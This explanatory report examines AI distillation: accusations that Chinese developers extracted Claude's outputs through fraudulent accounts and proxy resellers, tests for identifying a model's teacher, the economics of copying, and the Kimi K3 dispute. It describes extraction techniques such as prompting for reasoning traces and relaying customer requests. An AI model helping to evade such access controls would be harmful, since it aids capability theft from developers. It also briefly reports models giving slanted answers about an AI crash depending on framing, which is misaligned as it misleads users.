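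American developers could also publish more open models, so that customers who want a cheap model don't have to choose a Chinese one. Doing so could serve the developers' own interests. In a 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison reproduces from court records, Sam Altman proposed releasing a small model that people could run at home, partly to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful ones and to make it harder for new efforts to get funded.

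Sequoia, another venture capital firm, wants frontier developers to sell permission to distil their models. It says American capabilities now reach American builders indirectly. Chinese companies allegedly extract them without permission and release open-weight models, which American companies then legally train on. Sequoia proposes that frontier developers instead sell training rights directly to verified companies in the United States and allied countries. The rights would cover defined capabilities, could trail the newest models by some period, and would come with metering and audits. Developers could withhold the most dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. If no such market developed voluntarily, the government could make selling these rights a condition of major AI contracts.

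The model of lead time in the previous section shows what such a licence would have to earn. If licensed rivals are the first to arrive, the developer breaks even when total licence fees $F$ make up the shortfall between its costs and its own earnings. In the same symbols as before,

$$F = C - nT - (m-n)L$$

With the same invented figures, if licensing produces a rival after six months, the licence income must cover the developer's whole $900 million loss. If the rival arrives after nine months, the income needs to cover only $300 million, because each month of delay is worth $200 million to the developer.

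The calculation fails if an unlicensed copy arrives first. The developer then loses its high earnings, however long the licence makes honest customers wait, and those customers can learn from the copy for free if its weights are open. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that strong open-weight models are already removing the need to use Claude or GPT as teachers. A licence is therefore worth buying only while customers can learn something from the frontier model that they can't learn from free ones, which is why Sequoia wants to keep raising the cost of foreign distillation.

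Others would go further than a voluntary market. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said he "would do nothing" about Chinese distillation and that there could be an "American distillation regime". Thompson's law would let American companies distil at the ordinary API price, and frontier developers could not refuse them or charge them extra for distilling. Gruber (2026) quotes Thompson as saying that "labs on the frontier will be fine". His law would remove the payment that Sequoia's licence is meant to provide, which matters if he is wrong.

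## Who trains on whose outputs

Almost nobody disputes that AI developers train on one another's outputs, but it is much harder to establish who does it against the owner's wishes. A model's owner can see the requests sent to it but not how the answers are used, and copiers seldom disclose what they did with them. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from companies that say others have copied them.

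### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic has published the most detail. In February 2026 it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three companies had gained access through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They used proxy resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 such accounts at a time and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

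By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek was responsible for over 150,000 exchanges with Claude. Some of its prompts asked Claude to write out reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which yields step-by-step training text even if the owner hides the model's real reasoning trace. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, or write politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered coding, data analysis, images and software tool use, and the company later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges concentrated on coding and tool use.

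Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. Many honest customers also switch to new models immediately, so the speed alone proves little. But Anthropic matched the campaign's timing to MiniMax's public product plans, and saw the requests before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

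Anthropic's accusation covers both who sent the requests and why. To identify the senders, Anthropic cites IP addresses, technical infrastructure, the metadata attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it used the metadata to trace requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That would be strong evidence, but Anthropic's post describes the metadata without reproducing any, so outsiders cannot check it.

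Anthropic infers the purpose of the requests from their pattern. Its example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and asks for complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like an effort to produce training data. An innocent customer would have no obvious reason to send them from false accounts.

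### Larger counts, and what they include

Anthropic's later figures are much larger. In June 2026 it accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a letter reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below are each count divided by the number of days in its period.

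| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate is more than half as high. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in Alibaba's earlier total fell in May and early June, the later total leaves about 122 million for the following eight weeks. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with about 640,000 a day before. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic, or Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba requests that it had missed or assigned to nobody in June. Alibaba did not immediately respond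 to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

Some of the exchanges in these counts began as ordinary customer requests, not as questions a copier designed to extract something. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges to train on. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests this way, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with requests from some people who used its models through outside coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then replayed their sessions through Claude to produce training data.

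Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help with its research and build infrastructure for training models. The exchange counts show how heavily these companies used Claude, but they are a poor measure of how many training examples they obtained.

The counts also leave out some copying altogether, and two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, have no count. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax allegedly set up a reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. Anthropic infers that the reseller's purpose is to collect conversations for training, because it offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own.

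If the relaying happened, it also exposed the Chinese companies' customers. Anthropic says it received camera footage of one person in Chengdu from a user it thinks the Chinese army employed, and working passwords for a Russian government database linked to the defence ministry. These details make the story more credible than a count alone would. Outsiders could test part of it by comparing answers from a company's paid service with those from the open weights of the same model.

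### Other accusers

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, early in 2026. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Google also accused Chinese rivals that February. Google's threat tracker that month described extraction attempts by private companies and researchers around the world. When the White House took up the accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

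The Reuters review of November 2026 found Chinese organisations training on American models' output. This evidence comes from outside the accusing companies, and many of the documents came from the Chinese organisations themselves, which had no interest in helping Anthropic's case. The review doesn't confirm Anthropic's counts, though, and a researcher can train on an American model's answers without having lied to get them.

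### The American agencies' advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further than the companies in a September 2026 advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. Anthropic's September report names all of these companies except StepFun, and also names Xiaomi and SenseTime.

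The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They infer this from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale shows only how much effort the companies put into copying. Judging whether copying was the core of their work would also require knowing how much they spent on everything else and how good their models would have been without copying. The advisory lists the American models that DeepSeek and Moonshot copied and the skills they sought, but it doesn't explain how the agencies know this.

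Those lists contain errors. The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and of the twelve models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o had certainly come out by then. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, after the period the advisory describes.

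The agencies may have had later versions in mind. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and issued V3.1 and V3.2 later that year, and the list of teachers would make more sense for those models. If so, the stated period is wrong, and most of the list is irrelevant to the original R1, the model that prompted OpenAI's accusation. The list also omits o1, OpenAI's main reasoning model in late 2024, although OpenAI had complained that DeepSeek extracted reasoning traces.

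The advisory's entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for MiniMax's M2, but Google released that model in November 2025, about three weeks after M2 came out. A later version of M2 could have used it.

Moonshot's list has 18 entries. One is GPT-3, a 2020 model whose outputs are of little use to a developer in 2025. Two others, "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", appear to be the same image generator, since Google used the second name as a nickname for the first. The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under a permissive licence. Anyone may download that model and train on its output, so Moonshot could use it without creating a false account or violating a ban on building competing models.

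The advisory's most contentious claim is that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the claim lacked evidence. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign, published the same month, names Opus, a different line of Claude models, but not Fable 5.

The advisory adds little to what the companies had already reported, because its mistakes concern public facts, the only part outsiders can verify. The accusations may still be true. The agencies may have good intelligence that they cannot publish, and whoever compiled the lists may have been careless.

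### American developers

American developers also train on the outputs of Chinese models. Sequoia Capital reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, pre-trained its model Inkling independently but began supervised fine-tuning with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. K2.5 has open weights, so this was lawful. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, some of what Inkling learned from K2.5 may have originally come from Claude.

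Many more companies build directly on Chinese weights. Sequoia cites an estimate that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. The House committees' November 2026 report gives the maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool, as an American example. These figures cover adaptations of models that their developers have published, so they can't show how common it is to train on a rival's answers.

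The evidence about xAI is better, because Elon Musk admitted under oath, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's technology. His testimony does not establish how much xAI copied or which of its models benefited, but the chief executive of a leading American developer was admitting to roughly what the Chinese companies deny. xAI is also an alleged victim, since the agencies' advisory lists its Grok models among those that Chinese companies copied.

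It is unknown how many other American developers break a provider's terms in this way, and detection methods probably overstate the Chinese share of the practice. Anthropic bars Chinese customers, so a Chinese developer has to use a false identity or a reseller, and Anthropic looks for both. An American start-up can open an account in its own name, pay with a company card and train on the answers. It looks like any other customer unless it sends requests in a very unusual pattern.

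The publicly documented large campaigns using false accounts are overwhelmingly Chinese. Training on a rival's outputs without permission is probably much more widespread, but nobody has a good estimate of how common it is.

### Asking a model what it is

People who suspect copying often ask a model its name. A Chinese model may say it is Claude for several reasons other than copying, so the answer is weaker evidence than it seems.

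A developer that collects web pages will pick up conversations in which an assistant is identified as Claude or ChatGPT, and public training sets contain them too. Instructions can also change the name a model gives. According to the agencies' advisory, MiniMax tried to make Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, respond as if it were a MiniMax product. If Moonshot did forward requests to Claude, a customer who asked "Kimi" its name and got the answer "Claude" may have been talking to Claude. In that case, the answer would show nothing about how Moonshot trained Kimi.

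A model that gives its own name correctly also hasn't been shown to be free of training on Claude's answers, because a careful developer can delete every mention of "Claude" from the answers before training on them.

### Statistical tests of ancestry

Owners can try to plant a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in their models' answers, but an outsider testing an existing model needs another method. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one that compares a model with an earlier version of itself. If the model has since been trained on a teacher model's answers, the later version should assign a higher probability to that teacher's writing than the earlier version did.

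The researchers put a set of questions to each candidate teacher and collect its answers. They then calculate how improbable each answer is to the suspected student, $S$, and to the earlier reference model, $R$. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the score is

$$f = \ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y)$$

where $\ell$ is the average over tokens of $-\log p$, the same quantity that supervised fine-tuning lowers. A positive score means that the student finds the answer more probable than the reference model does. The candidate with the highest average score is the likeliest teacher.

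Suppose, with invented numbers, that teacher A's answers have an average loss of 0.9 under the student and 1.4 under the reference model, and teacher B's have 0.7 and 0.8. B's answers are more probable under the student, so a test without a reference model would choose B. But B may just write simple prose that any model can predict well. The student's loss is lower than the reference model's by 0.5 on A's answers and by only 0.1 on B's, so the reference-based test chooses A.

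Rawat and colleagues tested how well this works on students whose teachers they knew. They fine-tuned four small models on answers from three teachers (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B) to two sets of questions. This gave 24 students, and they kept the 19 that had improved. They then used the test to pick each student's teacher from four candidates, including one that had taught none of the students. The questions in the test were different from those in the training data.

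The method identified the correct teacher for all 19 student models. In the clearest cases, the true teacher scored highest on every one of about 200 questions, which random guessing would achieve with probability $(1/4)^{200}$. Without the reference model, the same calculation was right for only two of the 19. Comparing the wording of answers worked for students of Llama but failed for every student of GPT-OSS, so there is good reason to distrust claims that one model "sounds like" another.

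Identifying the teacher is harder in a real investigation because it may not be among the candidates. Rawat and colleagues measure the gap between the top two candidates' average scores and report distillation only if the gap clearly exceeds a threshold set using models of known origin. It must do so on two separate sets of questions, and both must point to the same teacher. They correct for having picked the best of several candidates and require a significance level of 5%. These statistical checks guard against chance results, but two models that learned from the same source could still be mistaken for teacher and student because they resemble each other.

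The researchers applied the method to several well-known models. The best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B was DeepSeek's R1. R1 has open weights and a licence that allows distillation, so if the result is right, Alibaba trained on another Chinese company's outputs with permission. The researchers also examined R1 itself and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and found a separate clue for models suspected of being trained on the outputs of OpenAI's o1 and o3. Both o1 and o3 use unusual Unicode characters exceptionally often, and models trained on their answers do too. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which has an interest in the question, but the team has published its code, so others can repeat the tests.

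The near-perfect results come from simple cases, in which a student had one teacher and learned from it in its last stage of training. A commercial developer may mix several teachers, rewrite their answers, or use them to grade attempts in reinforcement learning. The researchers also dropped the five students that distillation had not improved, so the results exclude failed copying. They had trouble finding pairs they could be sure were unrelated, because developers have already trained so much on one another's models. They mostly chose models from different American companies, reasoning that legal constraints limit copying between them. If A taught B and B taught C, the test may connect C to A even if C's developer never queried A.

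The method also needs the probabilities that the suspected student model assigns to text it didn't generate. Anyone can calculate these for an open-weight model, but the owners of closed models rarely provide them. Outsiders can therefore check DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models for signs of training on Claude's outputs, but they need the owners' cooperation to run similar checks on Claude, GPT or Gemini.

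## How much a developer gains by copying

Proof that a company had trained on a rival's answers would not show how much its model improved as a result. In April 2026 Epoch AI addressed that question by asking whether a developer with a tenth of its rivals' computing power could keep up by inventing better methods, replicating their methods, or training on their models' outputs. Anthropic, for example, had spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

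None of these narrows the gap unless it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. If both become three times as efficient, the richer one is still ten times ahead.

Epoch AI doubts that innovation passes this test, because it thinks richer developers will probably innovate faster. Most of a developer's compute goes to experiments, so a richer company can try more ideas. Some ideas, such as the Transformer design behind current language models, also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. Still, scarce compute pushes developers to be frugal and take risks, and DeepSeek has invented several methods that others now use.

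Replication has worked better. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. But richer developers read poorer ones' papers too. A new training run also takes months, and the leaders use that time to move further ahead. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they can't simply look up what works.

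Training on rivals' outputs, known as distillation, was the most effective of the methods compared. Epoch AI offers what it calls a weak guess that distillation can give a developer broadly similar abilities for several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. A threefold reduction, for example, would shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage to about 3.3-fold.

The evidence for "several times" is thin. Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used techniques besides distillation, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the gain from distillation. OpenAI's small "mini" models are another example. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do worse on tests of factual recall. But OpenAI was distilling its own model,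 with access that no outsider has. It is also hard to convert Olmo 3's saving in data or the mini models' smaller size into a saving in compute. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, October 2026) still described the effectiveness and cost of distillation as unresolved.

### What R1's students learned

DeepSeek's experiments with R1 give a more direct measure of the gain from copying. The company fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, and Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME (a hard American mathematics competition), MATH (a broader, easier set of problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

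| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student is much smaller than R1, although they look similar in the second column because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. The student still got 91% of R1's score on AIME and 97% of its score on MATH.

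The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of it on AIME. AIME problems take longer solutions, which have more places to go wrong, and a small model makes more mistakes at each step. The smallest student's GPQA score overstates its ability, because the questions have four options and guessing would get 25%. Science questions also depend on facts, and a model with fewer weights can store fewer of them. Fine-tuning can teach a small model how to set out a calculation, but it won't supply a broad knowledge of chemistry.

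The estimated saving in compute depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that student models, which are trained on another model's outputs, needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to match them on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less on MATH. A developer that wants one narrow skill can save far more than one that wants a good general model.

These students also started from Qwen models that Alibaba had already paid to pre-train. The experiment shows how cheaply a developer can add reasoning to a good base model, which takes much less work than building one. Epoch AI describes R1's distillation as using the teacher's full token probabilities, but DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on 800,000 stored samples, which requires only text. An outsider could do the same with any teacher whose reasoning it could see.

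Earlier attempts at copying had gone much worse. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion weights on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training answers didn't heavily cover. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation.

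Reasoning traces changed this by showing student models the working as well as the answer. The models trained on R1's traces also had about 27 times as much training text as the largest set in the 2023 study, and they started from much stronger base models. The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to what copying can do now, though it is still a good reason to distrust a copy that merely sounds impressive.

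### How much text a copier needs

After Anthropic's first accusations, in February 2026, Interconnects estimated how much text the alleged campaigns could have produced. If each of the 16.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the total was between

$$16.4\text{ million} \times 10{,}000 = 164\text{ billion}$$

and

$$16.4\text{ million} \times 25{,}000 = 410\text{ billion tokens}.$$

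Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contained 20 billion tokens. The set used to distill R1 into other models contained about 4 billion, in 800,000 samples of roughly 5,000 tokens each. By Nathan Lambert's estimate, the two companies could have collected 8 to 20 times as much data as the Olmo 3 set and 41 to 102 times as much as the R1 set. He thinks that much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, the stages that follow pre-training.

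The assumed number of tokens per exchange may be too high. When a model works as an agent, taking many steps to finish a task, the software usually sends the whole conversation again with every request. Twenty requests that each add 1,000 tokens would send the model 210,000 tokens in total, but only 20,000 tokens of distinct text. If the estimate counts text about ten times over for this reason, the distinct text comes to 16 to 41 billion tokens, still roughly one or two Olmo 3 sets.

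DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges contain between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, not far short of what was needed to train the models distilled from R1. But Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. The models distilled from R1 were trained on more than five times as many samples, and Anthropic said that DeepSeek used some of its exchanges for grading and for politically safe answers.

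Buying this much text is cheap. In July 2026 Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, so 4 billion tokens would have cost $100,000 and 410 billion about $10 million. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies paid less by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. If DeepSeek needed only a few billion tokens, including them would barely change that figure. The figure also excludes the cost of DeepSeek's own earlier research and experiments, as Taboga notes, and that omission is more important.

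Using the text well is harder than buying it. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that good prompts are now often the hardest thing to get, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning data, struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models, and a smaller, unexpected model often worked better. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new domain. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead. A copier could collect similar problems, get a frontier model's solutions, and use them for a first round of fine-tuning.

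### Learning from one's own mistakes

Most of the work comes after that first round. Lambert expects a developer to generate and filter more data, then do extensive reinforcement learning. beren, a blogger who works at the AI developer Zyphra, likewise thinks that copied reasoning gives a model a useful start but that the big gains come from reinforcement learning.

A good start matters because reinforcement learning needs some successes to work with. DeepSeek's method compares 16 attempts at each question, and if all of them fail, there is no difference to learn from. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts. Only 1.6% of its groups will contain a success. If fine-tuning on a teacher's answers raises its success rate to 5%, the share of groups containing a success jumps to

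$$1-(1-0.05)^{16} \approx 56\%.$$

A small amount of copied data can save a lot of compute at the beginning. A developer can also do without it by generating many attempts, keeping the few good ones, fine-tuning on those and repeating. beren considers this workable but inefficient. DeepSeek's base model learned to reason without any fine-tuning first, though it may already have learned something from OpenAI answers on the web.

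A copier can't skip the reinforcement learning by using the teacher's attempts in place of the student's. The method in *DeepSeek-R1* multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

where the top is the probability that the model in training now gives the token, and the bottom is the probability under the model that generated the attempt. Normally these are two versions of the same model a few steps apart, and the ratio stays near 1. If a rival's model wrote the attempt, the bottom is the rival's probability, which its API seldom reveals. Even if the copier knew it, a token that the teacher found obvious and the student found very unlikely would have a ratio close to zero. The student would learn least from the tokens it most needed to learn.

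Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, but it has another one. The teacher's answers show the student what to do in situations the teacher reached, and a student that makes a mistake soon finds itself somewhere else. Suppose it goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and never recovers because it has seen no examples of recovery. In a task of $T$ steps, the expected number of wasted steps is

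$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right]$$

which grows at first with the square of the task's length, as roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$. With a 1% chance of error per step, the student wastes 2 steps of a 20-step task but 37 steps of a 100-step task. A student that could get back on track within three steps would waste only about 3 of the 100. Reinforcement learning gives it practice at this, because its attempts contain its own mistakes.

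This matters most for agents, whose tasks can run to hundreds of steps. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, distilled such tasks by having DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 invent them and recording the two models as they carried them out. The main phase of fine-tuning used every recording, whether or not the task had succeeded. Recordings that contain errors may show a student how to recover, but a weaker student will make different errors from its teacher's. The work shows that the technique is practical at a large scale, but measuring how much it contributes would require training the same models without the recordings and comparing the results.

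On-policy distillation combines the two approaches. The student writes its own attempt, and the teacher then supplies a probability for each token the student chose. In the notation used earlier for distillation, with $p$ for the student and $q$ for the teacher, training lowers

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \sum_j \left[\log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) - \log q(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\right], \qquad y \sim p(\cdot \mid x).$$

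In the earlier example of the coat with two discounts, the student gave the wrong token "80" a probability of 0.60, while the teacher gave it 0.07. If the student writes "80", the term for that token is $\log(0.60/0.07)$, or about 2.1, and training makes "80" less likely at that point in the answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training signal would indicate only that the final price was wrong.

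The method requires the teacher's probabilities for text it didn't write. Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute them in a single pass, so developers can use the method to distill their own models, and anyone can use it to distill an open-weight model (a shared vocabulary makes this much simpler). A customer of a closed API usually can't get these probabilities. The customer can send the student's attempt to the teacher and ask for a grade or a correction, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did, but each attempt requires a separate request. DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning run without prior fine-tuning lasted 10,400 steps, with 512 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The 150,000 exchanges Anthropic counted would have been enough to grade fewer than 3% of them. Lambert thinks DeepSeek used those exchanges for a small experiment or to train an internal grading model.

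Lambert concludes that distillation contributes less to the best models than it used to, because developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning. He uses other models' outputs to build open models, and beren says that Zyphra also distils, so both have reason to play down the harm. Even so, the training process supports their view. Copying can shorten the early part of post-training, but the copier still has to supply the base model, the practice tasks and the compute for the new model's own attempts at those tasks.

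### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the hardest test of these estimates, because it came close to the American frontier and the American government says that copying helped. On 22 July 2026, six days after K3's release, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable while praising "legitimate AI distillation", Axios reported. CyberScoop noted that he didn't explain how the government knew. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged copying "a heist". The security agencies later called the amount of Fable 5 data "significant" but gave no figure.

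Moonshot had already denied a related charge. On 21 July, Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, responded to rumours that K3 was distilled by saying that its improvement came from an original architecture (Li, *Kimi K3 Is a Hit, Moonshot Responds to the Controversy*, 2026, in Chinese). The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights that uses 104 billion of them for each token. It presents two new designs for passing information along a text and between the model's layers, and claims that all the changes together made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2, Moonshot's previous generation. Huang also said that a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, got the effect of 40 trillion tokens of training data from 20 trillion.

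A Chinese state newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily* (2026), used these innovations to argue that the accusation was amateurish. It cited Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, who had written that Moonshot built K3 from scratch rather than compressing another model. This is a good argument against the claim that K3 is a shrunken Fable, but it doesn't rule out distillation, which concerns the text a model trains on rather than its architecture. Moonshot could have invented every part of K3's design and still fine-tuned the model on Claude's answers.

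The release dates are a better defence. According to Shen, a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, wrote that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Nobody could pre-train a model of K3's size in that time, so most of K3's ability cannot have come from Fable.

A late round of fine-tuning would have been possible, though. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so fine-tuning K3 on 4 billion tokens would take

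$$6 \times (104 \times 10^9) \times (4 \times 10^9) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. A thousand chips that each managed $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would finish in under two hours. Moonshot could also have collected the data in time. At the average rate that Anthropic later reported for the company, fifteen days would yield 3.75 million exchanges, although Anthropic's account mentions Opus and not Fable.

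The steps that normally follow fine-tuning are the obstacle, which supports Lambert's doubts about Fable's role. But fine-tuning can come later, as it did for three of the K2-Horizon team's models, which were fine-tuned after reinforcement learning. A small late contribution from Fable is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely unless Moonshot had access before 1 July. Older Claude models are more plausible teachers because they had been available for much longer.

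K3's behaviour suggests that it learned from Claude somehow. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* (2026) collects early reports from users. One said K3 called itself Claude about one time in ten. Another said its reasoning followed Claude's habits, such as ending with decisions about formatting. A third found that K3, like Claude, rated an AI crash as less likely when the question was about investing in Anthropic. A model could pick up the name Claude from web pages, but such specific habits are harder to explain that way. Mowshowitz concludes that distillation from Claude is clearly part of the story and "clearly nothing close to the whole story".

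K3's size explains much of the rest. Moonshot's release post, *Kimi K3* (2026), calls it the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion weights, and Mowshowitz thinks its practical performance may be about what one would expect from its size. A preliminary score on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so it made no sudden jump that only copying could explain, though earlier copying may have contributed to the trend. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and had no commercial reason to flatter a rival, also wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance.

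Of the people Mowshowitz quotes, only Gavin Leech estimated how much K3 gained from Claude. He guessed that distillation from Claude accounted for 15% of K3's "outsized benchmark gains", meaning the part of its scores that seemed surprisingly good. He attributed 3 of the 15 percentage points to imitating Claude's outputs and the other 12 to using frontier models as judges, which grade training data or select the best of several answers. His guess for tuning the model to the benchmarks themselves was higher, at 25%.

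## Whether developers can keep their capabilities from being copied

How much a copier gains depends partly on what the model's owner lets it collect. A developer that sells answers can't withhold them, but it can try to make copying slower, more expensive or less useful. Kratsios was optimistic about this in April 2026, when Axios reported his argument that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves. But in tests so far, most defences either leave a copier with enough to train on or make the service worse for honest customers, and some do both.

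### Secrecy and guarded weights

The simplest defence is to tell rivals less. A developer can publish fewer papers and let staff see only the projects they work on, so that nobody who leaves knows the whole method. But outside researchers then lose access to the findings, and the developer's own teams learn less from each other. Secrecy may also delay rivals only briefly, as it did after OpenAI released o1 while revealing little about its training. Staff may still pass on what they know. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios.

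Developers guard their weights more closely than their models' outputs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the report of that name, lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the network. The limit works because weights take up so much space. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which would take a thief more than eleven days to copy out at one megabyte a second. Distillation needs much less data. The 4 billion tokens used to distil R1 come to roughly 16 gigabytes, and developers send out text like that as ordinary answers to customers.

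Anthropic designed these controls to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. It doesn't claim they would stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers, and it says no frontier developer can currently do that. It also expects stealing the weights to become relatively more attractive as its other defences close the legitimate routes.

### Controlling who gets access

Frontier developers check customers' identities, refuse to serve some countries and close accounts that break the rules. The proxy resellers that serve Chinese developers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or use API keys stolen from real customers, according to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*.

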